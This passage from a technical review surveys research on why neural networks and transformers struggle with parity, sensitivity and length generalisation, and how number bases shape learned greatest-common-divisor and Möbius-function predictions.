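Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma (1999), in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, showed that neutrality does not rule out generalisation. They trained networks with 20 hidden units on 1,000 of the 4,096 twelve-bit strings and tested them on 100 others. Plain backpropagation did poorly, as did a version with weight decay, which keeps weights small. Their method, BP-SOM, misclassified an average of 6.2% of test strings over ten runs. Nine runs had an error rate of about 1%, and the tenth was at chance.

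BP-SOM attaches a grid of cells to the hidden layer. Each cell stores a typical pattern of hidden activity and the label, odd or even, of the strings that produce it. Training adds a penalty when a string's hidden pattern is far from the nearest cell with the correct label. This pulls the hidden patterns into a few clusters, which makes it harder for the network to store each string separately.

The same paper reports results on another neutral task, naming the day of the week for a given date. The psychologist Dennis Norris had concluded that networks could learn this task only if a person divided it into steps. A network trained with plain backpropagation on one-fifth of the dates between 1950 and 1999 got 28.8% of new dates wrong. With weight decay, a single network performed almost as well as Norris's divided one, and BP-SOM did better still.

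More recent work has focused on sparse parity, in which the answer depends on only k of the n bits and the network must learn which ones. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on fresh random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

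Barak and colleagues found that the weights improve steadily throughout the long plateau, although training looks like blind search because guessing all but one of the relevant bits gives no advantage over guessing none. A small example shows how the weights can improve. The input is five bits, each ±1, and the answer is the product of the first two. A single hidden unit, whose weights all start at 1, outputs the weighted sum of the bits when that is positive and 0 otherwise. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and answer, the first gradient step, averaged over all 32 strings, raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the three irrelevant ones by 1/16. The changes differ because whether the unit is on depends more strongly on single bits than on products of three. For long strings of n bits, k of them relevant, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2),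 so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

This mechanism doesn't settle Thornton's case, in which all four bits matter. Another result from Barak and colleagues is more relevant. When they trained on a fixed, fairly small set of strings, they often saw grokking, the late generalisation also seen in modular addition. Thornton recorded his results once the training error was negligible, so he would have missed any later improvement. It is unknown whether his networks would have improved with further training.

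Follow-up work has found ways to make networks generalise sooner. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a modified form of gradient descent with which networks typically generalised after only a few passes through the data, including on the parity of two bits hidden among 400. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) changes the inputs instead of the training method. If some bits are more often 1 than 0, single bits become correlated with products that contain them. On a function that depends on six of 50 bits, training sped up as this imbalance grew.

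Parity over all the bits can still be hard to learn when training has no dead ends. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, for parity in a tree-shaped model, there are no spurious local minima, which are points where training could get stuck for good. But from a half-learned state, every downhill path starts out almost flat, and the start gets flatter as strings get longer.

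Success on unseen strings may also be temporary. Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, trained a transformer on 963 of the 2,048 possible 11-bit strings to give the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on up to all eleven. In 24 of 30 runs, the network learned to generalise and then got worse on unseen strings within 220 passes through the data. At least 20 of these runs later recovered.

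### Simple formulas on unseen inputs

Leaving out a whole kind of input, instead of random strings, allows a more exact prediction of the errors. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on 15-bit strings in which the answer was the product of the first two bits, x₀x₁. They left out every string in which both of these bits were −1. On all the remaining strings,

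x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1,

so the training data fit the product and the sum equally well. On the missing strings, the product is +1 and the sum is −3. A transformer learned a function very close to the sum, and so did a network with a fixed, random first layer.

Abbe and colleagues call the sum the min-degree interpolator, meaning the formula that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on long products. A formula's degree is the number of bits in its longest product. Abbe and colleagues prove that some simple kinds of network learn this sum. Ordinary feedforward networks with several layers showed the same preference, but more weakly.

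This is Thornton's experiment with two bits instead of four. The learner in the earlier calculation, which output −15 times the correct answer, also found the min-degree interpolator. With n bits and one missing string, that interpolator outputs −(2ⁿ − 1) times the correct answer on the missing string, which is −3 times the correct answer for two bits.

The theory also predicts how networks will fail when they train only on strings with at most r ones. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one formula of degree r or less fits such data. For r = 2, its value on a string with m ones is 2m² − 4m + 1, where a positive value means even and a negative value means odd. This gives the correct values of 1, −1 and 1 for zero, one and two ones, then 7 for three and 17 for four. The value stays positive for all longer counts, so the formula is wrong on every odd count above two. For any r, the formula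 changes sign r times between zero and r ones. A polynomial of degree r can't change sign more often than that, so the formula's sign stays fixed for larger counts while the correct answer keeps alternating.

Abbe and colleagues tested this setting by training a feedforward network on 15-bit parity. As they lowered the maximum number of ones in the training strings step by step from 10 to 6, the network's function relied less on the full 15-bit product and more on short products. They did not measure the error rate for each number of ones, so the alternating error rates remain a prediction.

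Other studies suggest that the preference depends on the network's design. Very wide fully connected networks behave like kernel regression, a classical method, and *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that full parity is hard for every kernel of the type that describes these networks. In *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021) chose the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its summed input, to suit the symmetry of parity. Their network did much better than a standard one.

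The BP-SOM results are further evidence that networks can learn parity despite a preference for low-degree formulas. On twelve-bit strings, a formula with products of at most five bits has 1,586 adjustable coefficients, generally enough to fit any 1,000 training labels. A strict preference for low degree would therefore have led Weijters and colleagues' networks to fit the training labels without learning parity, but nine of the ten learned it.

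### Hidden units that count ones

Networks that do compute parity can use several internal methods. The textbook method for four bits takes the three hidden units described earlier for three-bit parity and adds a fourth, which switches on at four ones and has an output weight of −1. cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, an informal reproduction of a 1986 experiment by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, trained a network of this size on all 16 strings and examined its hidden units. Two were count thresholds, one switching on at two ones and the other switching off at three. The average activity of the other two peaked at intermediate counts.

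The experimenters set the starting weights to encourage the two thresholds, so even these are weaker evidence than they appear. Across ten training runs with different random weights, few networks came close to the textbook method.

Removing one unit from the textbook network after training would cause errors on particular counts. The table lists the strings the network would get wrong if the remaining output weights stayed fixed, and those it would get wrong if they could adjust.

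| Lost unit switches on at | Wrong after removal | Wrong after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 or 3 ones (8 strings) | 0 ones (1 string) |
| 2 ones | 2 or 4 ones (7 strings) | 1 one (4 strings) |
| 3 ones | 3 ones (4 strings) | 3 ones (4 strings) |
| 4 ones | 4 ones (1 string) | 4 ones (1 string) |

Without the second unit, for instance, the network cannot distinguish strings with one 1 from strings with two. If its output weights can adjust, it makes the fewest errors by answering "even" for both, which misclassifies the four strings with one 1 rather than the six with two. Removing the unit from a trained network leaves the other weights unchanged, and the network misclassifies strings with two or four 1s instead. Errors after an ablation therefore need not match those of a network that never developed the unit.

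A bump requires weights of both signs, because the total in a unit that only counts ones moves in one direction as the count rises. For example, a unit could add the first two bits of a four-bit string, subtract the last two and switch on when the result is at least 1. It would be on for half of the strings with one or three ones, for one of the six strings with two, and for no others. In cybertronai's network, both bump units had weights of mixed sign, and one responded strongly to only some of the strings with one or three ones. Losing such a unit would cause errors on particular strings, so sorting the errors by count would show only partial error rates.

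Weijters and colleagues found a tidier version of the same idea in a BP-SOM network. Six of its twelve inputs had negative weights to every hidden unit, and the other six had positive weights. The hidden layer computed a checksum, the number of ones among the inputs with positive weights minus the number among those with negative weights. This checksum is odd or even whenever the total number of ones is, because subtracting a whole number changes parity in the same way as adding it.

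If such a network gave the wrong answer whenever the checksum was 0, it would fail on 924 of the 4,096 strings. Sorting the strings by number of ones would hide this rule, as it did for the threshold unit centred on 0011 in the previous section.

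## Parity in transformers: sensitivity and string length

Weijters and colleagues' network found the parity of a string by counting. A transformer can also count, because attention combines information from many positions at once, but neighbouring counts become hard to tell apart on long strings. Recent theory describes this difficulty using a quantity called sensitivity.

### Sensitivity and the errors it implies

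The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of one length. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity on n bits has sensitivity n at every string, the highest value possible. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 everywhere.

Majority, which is 1 when more than half of the bits are 1, has a sensitivity that varies between strings. For 100 bits, the sensitivity is 50 at strings with 50 ones, 51 at strings with 51 ones, and 0 at the remaining 84% of strings. The average is about 8, and it grows roughly as √n with string length n.

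Average sensitivity can also be calculated from the Walsh–Fourier expansion described earlier. A product of k bits has sensitivity k, and the average sensitivity of any function with outputs ±1 is the sum of c(S)² × |S|, where |S| is the number of bits in the product. A preference for low sensitivity is therefore closely related to the preference for short products that Abbe and colleagues found.

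A network whose function has low average sensitivity must get many parities wrong. Take two strings that differ in a single bit. Their parities differ, so if the network gives both the same answer, exactly one answer is wrong. For a function with average sensitivity a, the share of such pairs with equal answers is 1 − a/n. Each string belongs to n pairs, so the error rate is at least

½ × (1 − a/n).

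The threshold unit from the earlier four-bit table has an average sensitivity of 1.5, so it must compute parity incorrectly on at least 5/16 of strings. It makes exactly five errors on the 16 strings. A function on 100 bits with an average sensitivity of 8 computes parity incorrectly on at least 46% of strings.

### How attention dilutes a single bit

An attention head gives every position a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the head outputs the average of the bits. For 100-bit strings with 50, 51 and 52 ones, the averages are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the correct answers are even, odd and even. The rest of the network has to reverse its output each time the average changes by 0.01. With 1,000 bits, the change shrinks to 0.001. Majority needs only one such reversal, and for the first-bit function a head can put nearly all its weight on one position.

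A transformer can magnify small differences with large weights or with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation is a standard step that subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at each position and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. The list (0.49, 0.51) has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it becomes (−1, 1), while (0.51, 0.49) becomes (1, −1). A change of 0.02 in each number therefore becomes a change of 2. In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the variance to prevent division by zero, which also limits the magnification.

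Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, call this magnification "blowup" and multiply it up over the layers. They prove that

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where C depends on the size of the weights and H is the number of attention heads in a layer. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. A transformer that computes parity on longer strings therefore needs larger weights, more blowup, or both. For majority and the first-bit function, the right-hand side does not grow, so the inequality demands nothing extra.

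In their experiments, among transformers trained on parity at one length, those with smaller weights had more blowup. With longer strings, the sum of the weight size and the logarithm of the blowup rose, as the inequality predicts.

### Why the solution is fragile

Large blowup occurs only where the numbers in a list are nearly equal. A small random change to the weights usually makes those numbers less equal, so the blowup shrinks and single bits lose their effect on the output. This is the main idea behind Hahn and Rofin's second theorem, which concerns sharpness. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. A minimum of the loss is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it.

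Suppose that the outputs are +1 and −1. In the limit of very long strings, the theorem guarantees that even for tiny movements, sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that is negligible when the network is wide compared with its depth. For parity, this ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, on every string. For the first-bit function the ratio is 1/n and for majority about 1/√n, so the guaranteed sharpness vanishes as strings get longer.

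The theorem implies that a network may be very close to a correct solution and make no errors on the lengths in its training data, but the remaining deviation in its weights will cause errors once the strings are long enough.

Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness in transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other three functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. The researchers discarded runs that failed to converge, so these measurements describe only successful runs. Those runs also show that transformers can learn parity at a fixed, moderate length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

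The same theory suggests two reasons why training favours functions of low sensitivity. Weights that produce high sensitivity fill only a small part of the space of possible weights, so random starting weights almost always produce low sensitivity. Gradient descent also tends to settle in flat regions of the loss, although Hahn and Rofin take this from other research and do not prove it for transformers. Their theorems describe the shape of the loss but do not cover how training moves through it.

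They tested the preference for low sensitivity on random functions of ten bits. Such a function has an average sensitivity of about 5, because flipping a bit changes the answer half the time. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, then had it label all of them. The completed function was less sensitive than the original, especially when the training set was small. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 labels from either the original function or the completed one. The completed function led to flatter minima. This supports a link between flatness and low sensitivity, but on strings far shorter than those the theorem covers.

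### Transformers that do compute parity

Sharp minima are hard to find, but they exist, and in 2022 Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity. Their construction marks position i with the number i/n, where n is the length of the string, so the marks change with the length. Later constructions avoided this but relied on other unusual features, such as attention that puts all its weight on one position or layer normalisation with ε set to zero.

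*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes these requirements but uses four layers. Its construction has ordinary attention and no layer normalisation. The positional encodings do not depend on the length of the string, and they grow no faster than a polynomial in the position.

The same paper proves that one layer is not enough to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Once the last bit is fixed, every number an attention head outputs there is a ratio of two weighted sums of the other bits. A fixed set of polynomial conditions on these sums decides the answer for strings of any length. Functions of this kind have an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, far below the n that parity requires. By the calculation above, the error rate of a one-layer transformer on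 random strings must approach 50% as the strings get longer.

A transformer can also compute parity by going through the string from left to right. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote a short program for this and compiled it into the weights of a transformer. In each layer, one more position combines its bit with the parity of everything to its left, so a string of n bits needs n − 1 layers. All the layers share the same weights. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't process long strings this way and has to take a shortcut.

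Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights computes a function that has some strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length. Parity has no such strings. So although weights that compute parity at all lengths exist, they have measure zero, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.

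Their result is even stronger when ε is above zero, meaning that an answer counts only if it clears a fixed margin of confidence. The model can then compute only constant functions on very long strings, whatever its weights. This does not contradict the four-layer construction, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues accept the most probable token, however narrow its lead, and use position numbers that grow without limit.

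However, measure zero is a poor guide to difficulty at practical lengths. The first-bit function also has no strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem applies to it too, yet every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on it with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. The theorem guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0 at length N, where D is the network's width and L is its number of layers. For a width of 512 and six layers, this exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 310, so the guarantee cannot hold for shorter strings.

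Their experiments are more informative about ordinary lengths. In 500 transformers with random weights, the vast majority of 100-bit strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. Networks trained on 10,000 strings computed majority perfectly. Training on parity raised the sensitivity at some strings, but the networks did not reach the required 100 at every string.

### Which strings go wrong

Low average sensitivity implies that a network will make many errors on parity, but does not determine which strings the network will get wrong. The most detailed measurements are in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned four sizes of Google's LaMDA on parity with strings of 10 to 21 bits, then tested them on strings of 3 to 40. The models did well on the lengths they had trained on and poorly on longer strings. Model size made little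 difference across a range from 244 million to 64 billion weights.

Longer random strings also contain more ones, so this test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of ones. About 92% of random 40-bit strings have at least 16 ones, compared with just over 1% of random 21-bit strings, the longest in training. Anil and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every string had 30 bits and only the count of ones varied. They trained on counts from 10 to 20 and tested on counts from 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% on the trained counts and about 50% on the others.

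That 50% did not come from random guessing. Accuracy on individual untrained counts swung between 0% and nearly 100%, because the models tended to answer 0 when the string had many more zeros and 1 when it had many more ones. As a surrogate rule, this gives:

| Count of ones | Answer | Counts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Always even | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 10 to 20 | Correct parity | All |
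| 21 to 30 | Always odd | 21, 23, 25, 27, 29 |

If the models always followed this rule, they would be right on 9 of the 19 untrained counts, or 47%. Abbe and colleagues' formula predicts this alternation for counts above the training range, but it assumes training on all the smaller counts, and these models had trained on a band in the middle.

The natural explanation is that the models count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd or even. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proposes a similar mechanism, in which attention adds up the bits and the feedforward part reduces the sum modulo 2.

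The feedforward part can learn this only for sums that occur often enough in training, as *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* points out. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) infers that such a network should fail both on longer strings and on strings of the usual length with unusually many or few ones. The 30-bit experiment confirms this. Shaw and colleagues also broke down accuracy by string length and number of ones, and found some generalisation to longer strings but none to strings with more ones than in training.

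Unseen counts may not explain every failure. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports on a task in which the answer is yes if a string contains an even number of a's and no more than 2k of them. The answer is no for every count above 2k, so for small k a network only needs to tell apart a few small counts, however long the string is. Transformers still failed to generalise to strings up to three times as long as those in training. On the corresponding majority task, accuracy on the longest strings stayed above 96%. For k = 32, accuracy on the parity task fell to 93.4% even at the trained lengths. One possible reason for the failure to generalise to longer strings is dilution, since four a's make up a smaller share of a longer string.

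Experimenters seldom publish parity errors in enough detail to distinguish these explanations. Most report accuracy only by length, and breakdowns by the position of the ones are especially hard to find. A single wrong answer, such as GPT-5.2's on 11000, is consistent with almost any of these explanations. Results also vary with training settings. Anil and colleagues found that models with nearly the same loss on trained lengths could differ widely on longer strings, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

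### Sporadic errors on flip-flop tasks

Transformers also make errors on long strings when sensitivity is low. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied a task that requires remembering one bit. A string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and the bit after "read" must match the bit most recently written. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1. With the instructions fixed, changing one bit affects the answer only if it is the last bit written, so the sensitivity is 1.

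Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 tokens in which 80% of the instructions, apart from the first and last, were "ignore". Nearly all the models made no errors on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on sparse strings (98% "ignore"), where the last write is typically about 100 instructions back, and on dense strings (10% "ignore"), where it is usually one or two back. The transformers made occasional errors on both, and the error rate varied between training runs and within the same run. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a string one token at a time and updates an internal memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs, after training on a twentieth as many examples.

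Distance alone cannot explain these errors, since they also occur in dense strings. Liu and colleagues propose several mechanisms. One is dilution, in which the correct position receives a smaller share of the attention as the number of positions grows. If it has 1,000 times the raw weight of every other position, it receives 99% of the attention among 11 positions but only 50% among 1,001. Another is that attention may concentrate on the wrong write. Training with a penalty on diffuse attention cut the error rate by about a factor of ten, but in some of the remaining errors, attention was concentrated on the wrong write.

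Across 10,625 trained transformers, the most effective remedy was adding sparse and dense strings to the training data, but even with this remedy only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. Unlike the parity errors on untrained counts, these failures are rare, and no known rule predicts them.

### Writing down the running parity

A language model can avoid computing a highly sensitive function in a single step by writing the parity of the bits so far after each bit. For 10110, these running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Each depends only on the one before it and the next bit, so every step has sensitivity 2, whatever the string's length. Hahn and Rofin prove a similar result for any procedure that keeps track of a fixed number of states. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

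Each step is easy to compute, but the model must also find the right two bits, a retrieval problem much like the flip-flop task. Anil and colleagues trained LaMDA to write out the steps, but it still failed on strings longer than those in training. They suspected that the model had not learned to handle larger distances or that it stopped writing too soon, so they added padding to give short and long strings the same number of tokens and the same relative positions. This helped only partly, and even the early steps were often wrong on the longer strings, although the model could do the same number of steps on shorter ones. They concluded that the extra tokens mainly drew attention away from the relevant bit.

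Stopping too soon can matter more on other tasks. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) attributes failures on long counting sequences to models ending their output early. On parity, a model that stopped early would give the parity of only part of the string, and on random strings that answer is right half the time.

Placing each running parity directly after its bit brings the two inputs to the next step close together. The transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* generalised to longer strings when they used written steps and had a built-in preference for recent tokens. Anil and colleagues also got much better results by showing a large model a few worked examples. In one such experiment, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the string.

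A constant error rate leads to a simple prediction. A slip reverses every later running parity until another slip reverses them back, so the final answer is right whenever the number of slips is even. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability e, the chance of a correct answer is

½ × (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ).

With e = 1%, accuracy is 91% for 10 bits, 72% for 40 and 57% for 100. Accuracy falls smoothly towards 50% as strings get longer and does not depend on the count of ones. By contrast, a model that relies on a memorised range of counts would alternate between right and wrong from one count to the next.

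## Greatest common divisors and the Möbius function: errors set by the number base

The difficulty of checking whether a number is divisible by 3 depends on the base. In base 10, a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3, because every power of 10 leaves remainder 1. Adding 1 to any digit changes this remainder, so a network has to use every digit, just as it has to use every bit to compute parity. In base 3, a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its last digit is 0, so the network only needs to read that digit.

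### Divisibility tests on the last digits

In base 10, the last digit determines divisibility by 2, 5 and 10, because the digits to its left contribute a multiple of 10. The last two digits determine divisibility by 4 and 25, and the last four determine divisibility by 16. In general, the last j digits in base B are enough to test divisibility by m if m divides Bʲ. No power of 10 is a multiple of 3, so no fixed number of final digits is enough to test divisibility by 3.

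Bases 30 and 31 are useful to compare because numbers up to a million have at most five digits in either, but the last digit determines divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 in base 30 and only by 31 in base 31.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports an effect of this kind on integer division by 3. In long division, each digit leaves a remainder that is carried to the next digit. In bases 6 and 12, this remainder depends only on the current digit, because the carried remainder is multiplied by the base, which is a multiple of 3. Networks needed several times fewer training integers in these bases than in the others. Which bases were easy depended on the task. When networks had to compute 5n + 1 instead of 3n + 1, the bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16.

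### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is the largest integer that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to read two integers between 1 and a million, written in a fixed base, and write their GCD in the same base. The program generated new random pairs throughout training, in batches of 300,000 called epochs. There are 10¹² possible pairs, so test examples almost never repeated training examples.

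Charton measured each model's accuracy on 100,000 random pairs. A second test used about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100 and counted how many of these 100 values the model predicted correctly. The table gives the best of six runs for some of the bases.

| Base | Primes dividing the base | Accuracy on random pairs | Correct GCDs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 68.9% | 5 |
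| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |
| 997 | 997 | 61.3% | 1 |

Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a model with fewer than 300,000 weights reached 93.3% accuracy, and one with 714 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, models of every size stayed at about 61%. LSTMs and GRUs, two similar older designs, also got only two GCDs right in base 31.

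Three rules describe the answers:

1. The model gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it predicts correctly are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest correctly predicted GCD that divides the true one.

In base 10, the correct values are the products of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with one from 1, 5 and 25. Thirteen of these products are no larger than 100. The third rule then gives the wrong answers:

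| True GCD | Divisors the model has learned | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 |
| 96 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 |

Charton's base-10 model gave each of these answers to at least 99.8% of the relevant pairs. The rule is an unusually strong surrogate for the model because, given only the highest powers of 2 and 5 (16 and 25), it specifies the wrong answer for each of the 87 GCDs that the model misses.

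The rules also held throughout training, as the list of learned divisors grew. In base 30, one model's list at first contained every product of one number from each of the sets {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5}. Around epoch 50, the model also learned 25, 50, 75 and 100. Before then, its answer for a GCD of 75 should have been 15 under the third rule.

Charton suggests that the models learn only divisibility tests that need no more than the last two digits. This fits base 420, where the model learned divisibility by 16 but not by 32, since 16 divides 420² and 32 doesn't. It doesn't fit base 10, where the model learned divisibility by 16 even though the test takes four digits. The limit probably also depends on the base and the length of training.

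### Accuracy and unequal classes

A model can be right on 84.7% of random pairs and still miss 87 of the first 100 GCDs because small GCDs are much more common than large ones. The probability that two random integers have GCD k is 6/(π²k²), which is 60.8% for 1, 15.2% for 2, 6.8% for 3 and 0.006% for 100. A program that always answers 1 therefore scores about 61%. The base-997 model did no better, and the base-31 model gained almost nothing from also getting 31 right.

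Adding up these probabilities for the 13 correct GCDs in base 10 gives 84.3%, close to the measured accuracy. The same sum for base 15 gives 71.2%, and the model scored 71.7%. Charton's formula for bases with several prime factors predicts 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, but it appears to be mistaken, and the three rules fit the results better than it suggests. The rules also imply that pairs with GCD 3 account for about 43% of the base-10 model's errors, although these pairs make up less than 7% of the test.

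In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) count the GCDs a model predicts correctly, because they consider ordinary accuracy overly optimistic for this task. After about a billion training examples in base 1000, models that saw 25 million pairs about 42 times each predicted 62 GCDs correctly, compared with 27 for models that saw fresh pairs throughout.

The best constant answer is a useful baseline even when the classes seem about equally common. Charton and Kempe also trained models to multiply two integers and give the remainder modulo 67. Some models scored 3%, about twice the 1.5% expected from random guessing, by always answering 0. A product is a multiple of 67 if either factor is, so 0 comes up about twice as often as any other remainder.

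Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested the language model Qwen3.5-2B on multiplication and checked whether each wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one. It did in 89.8% of units-digit errors and 92.7% of tens-digit errors. A randomly chosen wrong digit has the correct parity 44.4% of the time, which is a fair baseline for the tens digit. The baseline for the units digit is much higher, at 79.1%, because three-quarters of all products are even and the model's units digits were mostly even too. So although the two rates are nearly equal, only the tens-digit rate is far above its baseline.

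### Primes that do not divide the base

With longer training, some models learned primes whose multiples cannot be identified from their last digits. In base 1000, one model predicted 13 GCDs correctly after 84 epochs and then made no progress for about 100 more. Its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs, and by epoch 220 it predicted 22 GCDs correctly. The rules still hold if 3 is added to the list of learned primes, which changes the predicted answers for GCDs of 12, 15 and 21 from 4, 5 and 1 to 12, 15 and 3.

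No power of 1000 is a multiple of 3, so the model must have used more than the final digits. This happened in large bases, possibly because integers below a million have at most two digits in base 1000. A test that uses every digit then needs only two, compared with up to six in base 10.

Charton and Narayanan's transformers are harder to explain because they grouped inputs by their last binary digits even in odd bases, where no fixed number of final digits determines those binary digits. The transformers are very unlikely to have converted the whole number to binary. When Charton and Narayanan trained transformers to convert numbers between bases, only 8 of 108 models reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 2.

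### Changing the training pairs

The base-10 model cannot distinguish GCDs of 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on, since none of them is divisible by 2 or 5. About 84% of the random pairs in this class have GCD 1, so 1 is the best single answer for the whole class. The third rule therefore results from both the divisibility tests the model has learned, which determine the classes, and the frequencies in the training data, which determine its answer for each class.

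Charton separated the two by training on pairs in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. The classes stayed the same, but the model's answer for each class kept changing. After one epoch it answered 1 for the whole class above. Over the next four epochs its answer changed to 19 or 11, then 73, then 7, then 13. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in one epoch, while the number of correct GCDs stayed at 14.

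In base 1000, the same kind of training eventually made the model stop following the rules. By epoch 400, it was giving 18 different answers to pairs in its largest class. It then began to learn individual GCDs, starting with the large ones, and by epoch 740 it had learned 95 of the first 100. But it was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% of those with GCD 2, and 85% of those with GCD 3. Its accuracy on random pairs was therefore at most 60%, slightly worse than always answering 1.

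Less drastic changes worked better. Charton drew the training integers so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, which gave the model many easy examples. In base 10, the number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48 and accuracy rose to 97.6%, even though the test pairs were still uniformly random. The remaining errors in large bases followed the rules. In base 1024, for example, the model answered 1 when the correct GCD was any prime from 29 to 97, 7 when it was 49, and 14 when it was 98.

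Combining this change with a training set in which the frequency of each GCD k is proportional to 1/k raised the count to 65 in base 10 and to as many as 91 in larger bases. In base 2, however, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 16.5%, because the model had too few examples with GCD 1 to learn that answer.

### The Möbius function

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise n is squarefree, and μ(n) gives the parity of its number of prime factors, as 1 for even and −1 for odd. For example, μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12, μ(15) = 1 because 15 = 3 × 5, and μ(30) = −1 because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. μ²(n) is therefore 1 if n is squarefree and 0 otherwise.

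A network that reads n in an ordinary base can learn to recognise multiples of 4, 9 and 25, which is enough to predict μ² with about 97% accuracy. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, chose an encoding that does not directly show divisibility by these squares. The network received the remainders of n on division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For n = 25 the list begins 1, 1, 0, 4, 3. The 0 shows that n is divisible by 5, but no single remainder shows whether n is divisible by 25.

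Lowry-Duda trained transformers with about 10 million weights on 1.8 million integers below 10¹³. They learned quickly and then stopped improving:

| Task | Best constant answer | Accuracy of that answer | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 0 | 39.2% | 50.98% |
| μ²(n) | 1 | 60.8% | 70.64% |

The share of integer pairs with a GCD of 1 is also 60.8%, because a given prime divides both of two random integers as often as its square divides a single random integer.

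A model given only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 still predicted μ² with 70.1% accuracy. With remainders modulo the second hundred primes instead of the first hundred, accuracy was no better than chance. Models given the remainders modulo all of the first hundred primes also did poorly when asked for the remainder modulo 4, so they had apparently not learned to reconstruct the hidden information.

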